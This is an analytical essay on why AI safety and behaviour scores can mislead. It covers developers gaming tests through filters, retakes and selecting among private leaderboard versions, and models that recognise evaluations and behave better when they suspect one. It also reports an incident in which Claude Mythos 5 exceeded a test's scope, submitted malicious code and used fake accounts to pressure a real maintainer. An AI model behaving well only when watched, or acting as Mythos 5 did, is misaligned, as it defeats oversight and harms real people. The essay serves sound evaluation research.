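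Companies were already struggling with official tests before the current standard took effect. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times article on reviews by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials visited an AI company in Hangzhou to test its model. "We didn't pass the first time; the reason wasn't very clear," an employee said. The company asked its peers for advice, did some "guessing and adjusting", and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

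The Financial Times also spoke to staff at groups that helped companies through the process. This help has since become a small industry, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a short notice of a Wall Street Journal report. The notice compares the agencies, which help companies train their chatbots to meet the government's requirements, to test-preparation services. It describes a 2,000-question exam, but 2,000 is the minimum size of the standard's question bank, not of the sample.

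An agency that explains the rules and writes practice questions is offering ordinary preparation, much as a tutor would, but if it collects questions from its clients' past tests and passes them on to new clients, it is selling leaked questions. The accounts don't establish which is more common, or whether the models behaved differently after passing.

The Hangzhou company's experience also shows a drawback of keeping results secret. A company that doesn't know why it failed can't easily train on the exact questions it got wrong, which limits one kind of gaming, but it can't easily fix a real fault either. It has to guess what the examiners disliked, so it is natural to ask other companies what worked for them.

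*China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, Eulerpool's retelling of the Financial Times story, reports a Shanghai developer's remark that models have to answer during the tests but nobody is watching once they are live. The developer added that some major models now avoid the subject of President Xi altogether. If this is right, the limit on over-refusal changes how a model behaves in the test but has little effect on the live service. This is one anonymous comment, reported second-hand, so it is weak evidence. But any test before launch can miss how a model behaves later if nobody repeats it.

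### Filters outside the model

The Chinese content score applies to a model's unprocessed output, so a filter shouldn't improve it. In other tests, the tester often uses the model through the company's own service, and so scores the model and its filters together.

Spörer found by accident that a model's refusals can depend on the route a request takes to reach it. The study put 2,967 questions about annual reports to each model it tested, including eight models from Chinese companies. Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 questions as "high risk" when they went through Moonshot's own interface, but answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot's systems through another company. Eight of the refused questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi, and six concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically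 sensitive.

A tester would have counted 20 refusals through the first route and none through the second. Nothing suggests that Moonshot set this up to affect anyone's test. But a company could add or remove a filter for a test without changing the model, and an outsider who tried only one route could not tell.

Running a model on one's own computers removes the service's filters, but not what training has put into the model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted when people ran the model privately. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that three comparison models treated as unsafe. Because they kept only prompts that triggered censorship, the collection doesn't show how often R1 censors its answers. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese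 LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the blocking that companies build into the services themselves. So censorship weakens outside the official service for some models, but for others much of it is in the model.

Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were outright refusals. The other 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China, which R1 gave without its usual reasoning. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censored replies. A limit on refusals gives a developer some reason to prefer stock statements, since they let the model avoid a sensitive subject without adding to its refusal count. Naseh and colleagues don't establish that this is why R1 gives them.

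A company can fairly include a filter in the test if every customer gets it, because the filter is then part of the product. But a business that downloads an open-weight model gets the trained behaviour without the company's filters, so a harmlessness score measured on the company's own service may be too high for the downloaded model.

### Retaking the test

A developer can also pass a test by repeating it until the model scores high enough by chance. The Chinese test of questions that a model should refuse uses a sample of 300 questions and has a 95% threshold, so a model must refuse at least 285 to pass. Suppose a model would refuse 93% of all such questions. It should fail, because on average it would refuse only 279 out of 300.

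If the tester draws the questions at random from a very large bank, the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution. The chance of passing is

P(X ≥ 285), where X ~ Binomial(300, 0.93),

which comes to 10.3%. If the developer can try again with a fresh sample, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.103)^k.

After ten attempts this is 66.1%, although the model hasn't changed at all.

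These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the model has the same 93% chance of refusing each question. But the standard allows a bank of only 500 questions, so samples of 300 overlap heavily. If the model refuses the same 465 of the 500 questions every time, luck helps it much less.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one pass, very large bank | Chance of at least one pass, bank of 500 |
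|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 19% | 5% |
| 5 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 66% | 23% |

The small bank has the opposite weakness, of course, because its questions are easier to learn.

A bigger sample would nearly eliminate the luck. If the tester drew 3,000 questions from a very large bank, a model that would refuse 93% of the whole bank would have far less than a one in ten thousand chance of reaching 95% on the sample. This might cost too much, since the standard has people check these refusals by hand.

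There is no public evidence that any Chinese company has passed after ten tries. The Hangzhou company needed two, and it adjusted its model in between, so the calculation's assumption of independent attempts doesn't hold. Such adjustments can help a developer more than luck does. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated scoring on the same hidden questions as a form of contamination, because each score gives the developer a little information about the test. A developer that keeps the changes that raise its score and drops those that lower it is, in effect, training on the test very slowly.

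### The best of 27

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case in which the pressure came from the market. Before releasing it in April 2025, Meta tested many versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The resulting score measures what users like, not character, and later that month the GPT-4o update showed how far users' approval can differ from honesty. But the ranking strongly influenced the press and the industry, so companies badly wanted to do well in it.

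Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers have an interest in the outcome because they work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site. However, they learned about the private testing partly because they had submitted models themselves.

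Private testing produces a misleading score even if all the versions are equally good. Each version's score is its true level plus random error, because a different set of users voted on it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that any one version scores more than two standard errors too high is only about 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of 27 versions does is 46%. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 2.0 standard errors above the versions' common true level. The figure is 0.56 for the better of two versions, 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.5 for the best of a hundred, so the first few extra versions bring most of the benefit.

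Singh and colleagues checked this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, without telling the organisers that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. On the usual scale for such scores, a model rated 17 points higher would be expected to win about 52% of head-to-head votes. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so the difference isn't surprising. If those were the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

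In practice, versions of a model differ in quality, which makes selection more useful and the score less misleading than if they were all equally good. Two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in the company's internal tests scored 1097 and 1059. Suppose the true levels of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is again 11. On average, the best-scoring version would score about 46 points above the mean, and about 35 of those points would reflect a real difference. The company would have found a version that users do prefer, but its published score would be about 11 points too high.

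It isn't known how much Meta gained. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of the private versions, and their simulations don't settle it, since they report a gain of roughly 100 points from 10 versions in one place and roughly 50 points from 20 versions in another. But a company that can choose from 27 scores has an advantage over one that has to publish its only score. In one of the simulations, choosing the best score from several versions let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one.

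They also found that the site didn't guarantee that the version of a model on its leaderboard was the one available to the public, and they cite press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick on this point. This problem is separate from luck, because if the two versions differ, even a perfectly accurate score describes a model that customers can't use.

Companies that test private versions also gain useful data, because they can keep the questions users ask their models. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data to see how much this might help. They measured the effect on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks Chatbot Arena's ranking. When the share of Chatbot Arena data rose from zero to 70%, a model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. This is the most direct measurement here of fine-tuning for a specific metric,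 although the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves and the result doesn't show what any company did with its data.

A developer can easily avoid most of the misleading part of a score by choosing a version using one set of votes and publishing a score based on new ones. The new score still reflects any real advantage the version had, but little of the luck that helped select it.

### Choosing the test instead of the model

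A company with only one model can still choose between tests. A study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell gives some idea of how much it could gain. They had the judges from five benchmarks each mark the answers to all five sets of questions, which gave each of the 13 models 25 harmlessness scores.

Even when each benchmark used its own questions and judge, the same models got very different scores. Nearly every reply counted as unsafe on ForbiddenQuestions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average unsafe score was 0.57 on HarmEval but only about 0.2 on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. When the researchers kept the questions fixed and changed the judge, the median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points when they kept the judge and changed the questions. Changing the judge had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models.

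JailbreakBench's judge, which looks for specific harmful details, gave the steadiest results when the questions changed, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 points. The figure for StrongREJECT's judge, which also considers how convincing an answer is, was 14.2 points. A strict, explicit rule is therefore harder to exploit by choosing favourable questions, but it may miss harm that it doesn't mention.

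For some types of harm, a model's rank depended more on the benchmark than on the harm being measured. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method that Campbell, of Campbell's law, had published with a colleague in 1959. They checked whether results for the same harm on different benchmarks correlated more strongly than results for different harms on the same benchmark. Only four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly. For the category of hate, harassment and violence, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.39, while the correlation with other categories in the same benchmark was 0.72. For political campaigning, the figures were 0.37 and 0.76. A vendor asked for evidence about either category could probably find a respectable benchmark that made its model look good.

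A high score from a lucky retake tends to fall when someone repeats the test, but one from a favourable protocol will last, because a lenient judge will be just as lenient next time. The vendor can publish its method and invite anyone to reproduce the result, and they will get a similar score.

Testers also have some choice in how they calculate scores. In the tests that Shaik and colleagues studied, a safe reply scores 1, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a harmful one 0. A model too weak to understand a dangerous question may reply with gibberish, which counts as ambiguous. Suppose one model gives 60% safe and 40% harmful replies, while a weaker one gives 30% safe, 65% ambiguous and 5% harmful. The weaker model wins by 62.5% to 60%. It would lose by 30% to 60% if ambiguous replies scored 0, and win by 86% to 60% if they were left out. Shaik and colleagues found that reasonable scoring changes of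 this kind substantially reordered the 26 models they tested, even though the replies stayed the same.

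## Models that recognise the test

A model that can tell testers from customers can also answer them differently. For example, it might be franker with our restaurant investor when it suspects a test. In the invented example of a model that scores 94% on a sycophancy test but deserves 85%, this accounted for two of the nine excess points.

Three questions are easy to run together here: whether the model can tell a test from real use, whether it says so, and whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share d of test conversations and a share f of real ones, and that suspicion raises its chance of giving a good reply by Δ. The test then overstates its behaviour in use by

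(d − f)Δ.

A model that spots every test has no gap if Δ is zero. A model that changes its behaviour completely under suspicion also has no gap if it suspects customers as often as testers. The formula doesn't include the model's statements about being tested, though testers rely on them heavily because they are the easiest of the three to observe.

### Telling a test from real use

The simplest way to measure detection is to show a model a transcript and ask whether the conversation was a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Some were ordinary chats and others recorded AI agents at work, mostly on code. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, each with two possible answers, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

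The results are given as *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best, and all of them now have stronger successors, so current models probably score higher.

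An AUROC of 0.89 still allows many mistakes. If the scores for tests and real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, a model that flagged 80% of tests as tests would also flag about 19% of real conversations. That makes d − f about 0.61, so a two-point gap would require the model's replies to score about 3.3 points higher when it flags a conversation as a test.

Small choices of method, such as the wording of a question, can change these figures by more than the differences between models. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, it classified at most 5% of them as tests. When they asked where the same transcripts had come from, it classified more than 89% as tests. They chose the best questions for each model separately, because a fixed set could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

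How well models appear to spot tests also depends on which model wrote the replies in the real conversations. All the models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, giving them an average of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (test), compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it has nothing to do with whether a conversation was real. A benchmark that took its real conversations mostly from Claude would make every model look better at spotting tests.

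Asking about tests may also suggest the idea to the model. This doesn't change AUROC if it raises every score equally, but it might raise the scores of ambiguous real conversations most. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they didn't test.

Smaller open models are worse at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 chat transcripts, and only 24 clearly beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

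Much of this modest ability consisted of recognising a format. Nayan and colleagues also tested models on 5,733 prompts in which some real requests look like benchmark questions and some test questions look like casual chat. The best model scored only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, because they classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. Such a model would also mistake a student who pasted in a multiple-choice question for a tester, which raises f along with d and so shrinks the gap.

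### What models leave unsaid

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving. Even capable models stopped mentioning it when the researchers deleted instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking. Testers can therefore substantially change how often these remarks appear without changing the model.

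Researchers can instead look for awareness inside the model, using a *probe*. They record the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for test-like and ordinary prompts, then find a direction that separates the two groups. The position of a new prompt's activations along that direction is its probe score. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) separated test prompts from real ones this way in Llama-3.3-70B. Their probes correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests.

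Probes and models' own statements often give different results on whether a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the best probe separated tests from real prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between the probe score and the judge's rating of awareness was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six a random direction did better.

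Aranguri, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, measured how likely a model was to write "The user might be testing" at each point in its reasoning, whether or not it did. With Kimi K2.5, this likelihood already helped distinguish test prompts from real ones before the model had written anything, and after a single response it separated them with an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the model's actual statements gave only 0.75 after 100 responses.

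Whether a prompt ever led the model to mention a test explained 24.9% of the variation in Aranguri's measure, while whether the particular response mentioned one explained only 0.4%. Suspicion seems to depend mostly on the prompt, and the model mentions it in only some responses. This is a problem for any experiment that compares responses that mention a test with those that don't, because the model may be equally suspicious in both.

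### Whether suspicion changes the answer

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a joint study by Goodfire and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Aranguri and Bloom ran open models on about 19 benchmarks. The models mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly 3–6% of responses, and in those responses they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest.

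Prompts that look like tests may also be the ones that most deserve a refusal, so this comparison doesn't establish a cause. Aranguri and Bloom therefore restarted Kimi K2.5's reasoning just before and just after the model mentioned a test. They used FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests written like attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Mentioning a test made the model more likely to refuse.

The 18-point increase applies only to responses that mention a test, so it raises the benchmark's overall refusal rate by much less. If 6% of responses mention a test and each is 18 points more likely to be a refusal as a result, the overall rate rises by about 1.1 points. If the figures are 3% and 3 points, it rises by less than 0.1 points. Awareness that the model never mentions could add to this.

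Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reached a much less alarming conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026). They tested eight open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 500 questions each about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. In one experiment they inserted a sentence about being tested a third of the way through the model's reasoning, and compared the answers with those that followed an unrelated sentence. In another they cut the reasoning before the first mention of a test and reran it until the model finished without mentioning one.

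Knecht and colleagues measured the change in the mix of answers with Cohen's ω, for which 0.1 conventionally counts as small and 0.3 as medium. Inserting the sentence produced an ω of at most 0.06 on any benchmark, and removing mentions of the test produced at most 0.12. Putting the sentence at the very start had a larger effect, moving political answers 11.3 points towards neutrality. They infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

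Some models changed more than those averages. GPT-OSS-120b became 26.1 points more likely to choose left-leaning answers on the political questions, while other models that changed became more neutral. Most of the change on the safety questions came from Qwen3-32B.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that averages might mislead because a model's response can depend on what it thinks is being tested. A model that thinks the test is of its ability to follow instructions has a reason to comply with a harmful request, while one that thinks the test is of its safety has a reason to refuse. On 55 FORTRESS prompts that provoked a lot of test awareness, Qwen3-32B refused 35% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 43% when it mentioned a test of its capabilities, and 80% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

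They then inserted sentences of both kinds into reasoning that had mentioned no test. Compared with a plain "The user is testing me", all six sentences about safety raised the refusal rate, by 1.4 to 12.9 points, and four of the five about capabilities lowered it, by 2.3 to 10.0 points. (The paper labels these figures as changes in compliance, but its discussion makes sense only if they are changes in refusal.)

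| Study | Models and prompts | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aranguri and Bloom | open models, about 19 benchmarks | compared responses with and without a mention of a test | 3–18 points more refusals with one |
| Aranguri and Bloom | Kimi K2.5, FORTRESS | restarted the reasoning before and after the mention | the mention raised refusals |
| Knecht and colleagues | eight open models, four benchmarks | compared responses with and without a mention | differences of up to 3.7 points |
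| Knecht and colleagues | the same | inserted a mention a third of the way through | ω of 0.06 or less |
| Knecht and colleagues | the same | removed every mention | ω of 0.12 or less |
| Zhuang and Aranguri | Qwen3-32B, 52 FORTRESS prompts | inserted "my ability to refuse" or "follow complex instructions" as the thing under test | 21.9 points more refusals with the first |

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. They agree that Qwen3-32B changes its behaviour on safety questions, and disagree mainly about Kimi K2.5, whose safety scores barely moved in the study by Knecht and colleagues. The models in that study already behaved safely on nearly all the safety questions, which contained no attempts to get round their safeguards, so mentioning a test could do little to raise their scores. FORTRESS requests are harder to judge, and a small cue could change the model's response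 in either direction. I expect larger effects on any benchmark where models are close to undecided, and these are also the benchmarks that best distinguish between models.

Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning may also leave the suspicion in place. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning before it mentioned a test, the model mentioned the same kind of test again 66% of the time. Knecht and colleagues often gave up after 20 attempts to get reasoning that didn't mention a test. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to unstated awareness of being tested.

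Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that models can behave differently in tests even when their reasoning contains no detectable mention of being tested. They studied coding models deliberately trained to use type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of a test from the reasoning, a gap of 7.0% remained in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to have this habit, the results don't show how common such habits are in ordinary models.

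Researchers can also change the prompt and leave the reasoning alone. Jonnalagadda (2026), a draft study of 32,170 responses, found that the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than anything in the reasoning. Nayan and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. The models complied with 18.0% of them on average, with 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and with 12.2% when it said the situation was real. The last figure suggests that the models were not behaving better only because they expected to be graded.

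Calling a request hypothetical had the opposite effect on some models, raising compliance by 30 points in one of them. A hypothetical request isn't quite the same as a test, though, because it also implies that nobody will get hurt. Models that were better at detecting tests tended to change their behaviour less under different framings (a correlation of −0.79), even after allowing for model size.

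### Suppressing the signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of this evidence comes from open models because outsiders can't alter the internals of closed ones. Anthropic could alter those of its own model, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the results in a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The method, called *steering*, adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations as it runs, to strengthen or weaken whatever that direction represents.

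Anthropic's researchers first looked for representations that had grown stronger during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that these included "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", and that they became active when the model read a set of emails meant to lure it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that verbalised awareness fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40% in the strongest case, and that misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%.

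Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this is what one would expect if awareness of being tested had been restraining the model. Apollo tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release and, according to Fortune (2025), couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

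Steering may change more than a model's awareness of being tested. A model that has trouble representing "fake or suspicious content" might also be slower to notice a real scam, and so more likely to go along with it. Zhuang and Aranguri cite two findings that make this worry more serious. Directions meant to suppress awareness overlap with directions that represent the user's intentions, and in one large open model, unrelated directions suppressed awareness about as well as the dedicated ones.

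Steering has also produced the reverse effect. When Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards "test", harmful requests succeeded more often, and pushing them towards "real use" made the model safer. The changes were about 7.5 points, and steering in random directions had no such effect. Other researchers steered two reasoning models that could use tools. Qwen3 carried out 42% of harmful tasks instead of 20% when they reduced its awareness of being tested, whereas QwQ-32B carried out 56% instead of 36% when they increased it. So Δ can be positive or negative, and knowing that a model is aware of the test isn't enough to work out which way its score is wrong.

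Anthropic reports that the internal representations of its more recent Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### An attack on a real developer

A test that went wrong in July 2026, though it harmed nobody, is a more vivid example of suspicion accompanying worse behaviour. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software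 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

In its first report, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that these were real people. If the model hadn't, its conduct might be evidence that it misunderstood its surroundings rather than evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI adds that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks.

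If a sincere mistake had caused the attacks, correcting it ought to have stopped at least some of them, so the talk of simulation looks more like an excuse. But the replay really was a simulation, and the model may not have believed what the researchers told it about the target. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence without waiting for certainty, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

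Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, and more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. These two organisations have better access to the evidence than almost anyone else, so a customer who has only the scores is unlikely to be able to tell which explanation is right.

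### How rewards could favour awareness

Score pressure can encourage a model to behave better when it recognises a test, even if the developer doesn't intend this. Carmakers deliberately tuned engines to the series of speeds used in the official test, but a developer can get a similar result just by rewarding good behaviour where it can check it, because those situations may look like tests.

Suppose one training conversation in ten is a sycophancy test, which gives the model one point for honesty and nothing for flattery. Users rate the other nine, where flattery earns 0.2 points and honesty earns nothing. Suppose also that the model suspects 80% of the tests and 19% of the ordinary chats, as in the earlier calculation. (The rewards are invented.)

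| Model's habit | Reward from tests | Reward from chats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| always honest | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| always flatters | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| honest only when it suspects a test | 0.08 | 0.146 | 0.226 |

A model that is honest on the test but flatters users in chats gets the most reward, although nobody wrote a rule that rewards this behaviour. This happens only because the two sources of reward conflict. If flattery added no reward in the chats, the always-honest model would get more than the two-faced one, 0.10 compared with 0.08.

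A modest reward for honesty in the test can produce a two-faced model where a much larger one would produce an honest model. If w is that reward, which was one point earlier, the two-faced habit is the best of the three when w is between about 0.43 and 7.3. Below that range, flattering everyone is best. Above it, consistent honesty is best, because a two-faced model would lose too much on the tests it fails to spot. The upper limit rises as the model gets better at spotting tests. If it spots 98% of them instead of 80%, w has to exceed about 73 for consistent honesty to be best, and if it spots them all, no reward is large enough.

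Training doesn't always find the behaviour that earns the most reward, and it may well settle on simple honesty first. But selection can also favour models that behave better when tested. If a developer trains several versions and releases the one with the best sycophancy score, a version that improves under test has an advantage over one that is just as honest in ordinary use but doesn't.

Awareness figures could also come under pressure. A company embarrassed by how often its model mentions tests could train the model to stop mentioning them, but the type-hint experiments suggest that its behaviour might still change during tests. There is no evidence here that a company has done this.

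The closest thing to a direct test is training against *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The Longterm Wiki reports that this training cut OpenAI o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. This fits the account above, but awareness rose by only 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6, so the extra awareness can't explain most of the improvement unless much of that awareness went unmeasured.

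### Awareness during OLMo 3's training

The Allen Institute for AI published copies of its open OLMo 3 models from each stage of training, which allows a closer look at where test awareness comes from. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT). Next they learned from pairs of better and worse answers (*direct preference optimisation*, or DPO), and finally from rewards for answers that can be checked automatically (*reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR).

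If rewards for safe behaviour in recognisable tests were the main cause, awareness of tests should appear mostly at the stages that provide such rewards. Researchers measured how often the 32-billion-parameter version mentioned a test in its reasoning at each stage, using 444 harmful requests from five benchmarks and eight responses to each. The rate was only about 1.2% at the end of pretraining. It was much higher during SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and then rose during RLVR, by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on FORTRESS. OLMo 3.1 mentions tests nearly twice as often as OLMo 3, and the only difference between them appears to be about three extra weeks of RLVR.

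Copying explains the rise during SFT more simply than rewards do. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example answers that OLMo 3 was trained to imitate, and 21% of those the researchers checked on safety prompts mentioned a test. The fall after DPO is harder to explain, because the preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones (8% against 1.6%), which should have raised the rate. The fall may also depend on the prompts. On the honesty benchmark that Heidari and colleagues used, awareness fell after DPO in the smaller OLMo 3 model but rose slightly in the larger one.

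RLVR is the training stage that best fits the explanation that rewards teach models to recognise tests, but it typically rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and needn't involve a character score. Li and colleagues cite similar evidence that o3, after reinforcement learning on capabilities alone, began to reason about how it would be graded. Perhaps any training with an automatic marker teaches a model to reason about the marker. If so, pressure on character scores would add to a habit that developers already create for other reasons.

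The effect on behaviour was less clear. The researchers compared responses to the same FORTRESS prompt, some of which mentioned a test and some of which didn't. The difference in refusals between the two groups generally grew during RLVR, but it varied a lot from one copy of the model to the next.

Heidari and colleagues' probes help to separate a model's ability to detect a test from its tendency to mention it. The probes could distinguish tests from real prompts even in the OLMo 3 base models, before any post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the distinction clearer, and later stages hardly changed the direction that represents it inside the model. So this ability seems to come largely from pretraining on ordinary text and from SFT, while later training changes how often the model mentions being tested.

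General capability probably also contributes, since newer closed models are better at spotting tests. Size alone matters less. Among the open models that Nayan and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to AUROC, whereas instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17. Some of the gain from tuning may just reflect a better grasp of the question, because untuned models often struggle to answer any question directly.

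Models may also learn to behave differently under evaluation from reading about evaluations. Hua and colleagues taught a model to use type hints under evaluation partly by training it on invented documents that said it should. Real training data now contains many discussions of models that behave well only when watched. Knecht and colleagues warn that future models could learn from these discussions to associate being watched with behaving well, even if current models rarely act on that association.

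No study found so far separates the effect of financial or legal pressure from these other causes. Doing so would require something like two teams training copies of the same model with the same data and computing power, where only one team's payment or permission to release depended on the score. OLMo 3's stages differ in their data and training methods, but its developer had no stronger financial or legal incentive to achieve a particular refusal score at one stage than at another.

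## Secret, random and regularly changed tests

Some testers, such as Gray Swan, use a *private benchmark*, a test whose questions they withhold from developers. Secrecy can greatly affect scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a check that gave 20 models both published questions and unpublished ones of matching difficulty. Some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the published questions. Secrecy might also make developers improve their models in ways the tester never thought to ask about.

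### The evaluation game

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this possibility as a game between a tester and a developer. The game has a finite collection of tasks, F, which contains everything that matters in use. A task can be a single question or a whole set of questions, and each task has a weight, μ, for how much it matters to society. The tester and the developer each know some of the tasks, and there may be others that neither has thought of. Developers often know about tasks that testers don't, because developers can afford large private tests.

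The tester first announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer then trains its model, and after that the tester draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest expected score, while the tester wants the model to do well on the whole of F, weighted by μ, including the tasks it doesn't know about.

Suppose people ask a chatbot equally often about money, health and relationships, but the tester has never considered that it might flatter people about their relationships. The developer can choose how frank to make the chatbot on each subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. The squares of the three levels can't add up to more than 1, so past a certain point, making the chatbot franker on one subject means making it less frank on another. The developer's best choice depends on what it expects the test to contain.

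| What the developer expects | Money | Health | Relationships | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money and health, half each | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 |
| money 40%, health 40%, relationships 20% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| a third each | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If the tester publishes its list, the top row applies and the developer does nothing about relationships. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published test can't rule out this kind of failure if it leaves something out. Whatever the scoring rule, there is some set of real needs for which the developer's best response is not the best model for society. The score depends only on the published tasks, so it can't reward anything else. Other behaviour may still improve by luck, but the developer earns nothing extra for making sure that it does.

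Suppose the tester says only that it will draw one task at random from a secret list. The developer has to guess what is on the list. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance of a question about relationships, it moves to the middle row. This recovers about four-fifths of the lost value, even though the secret list has no such question.

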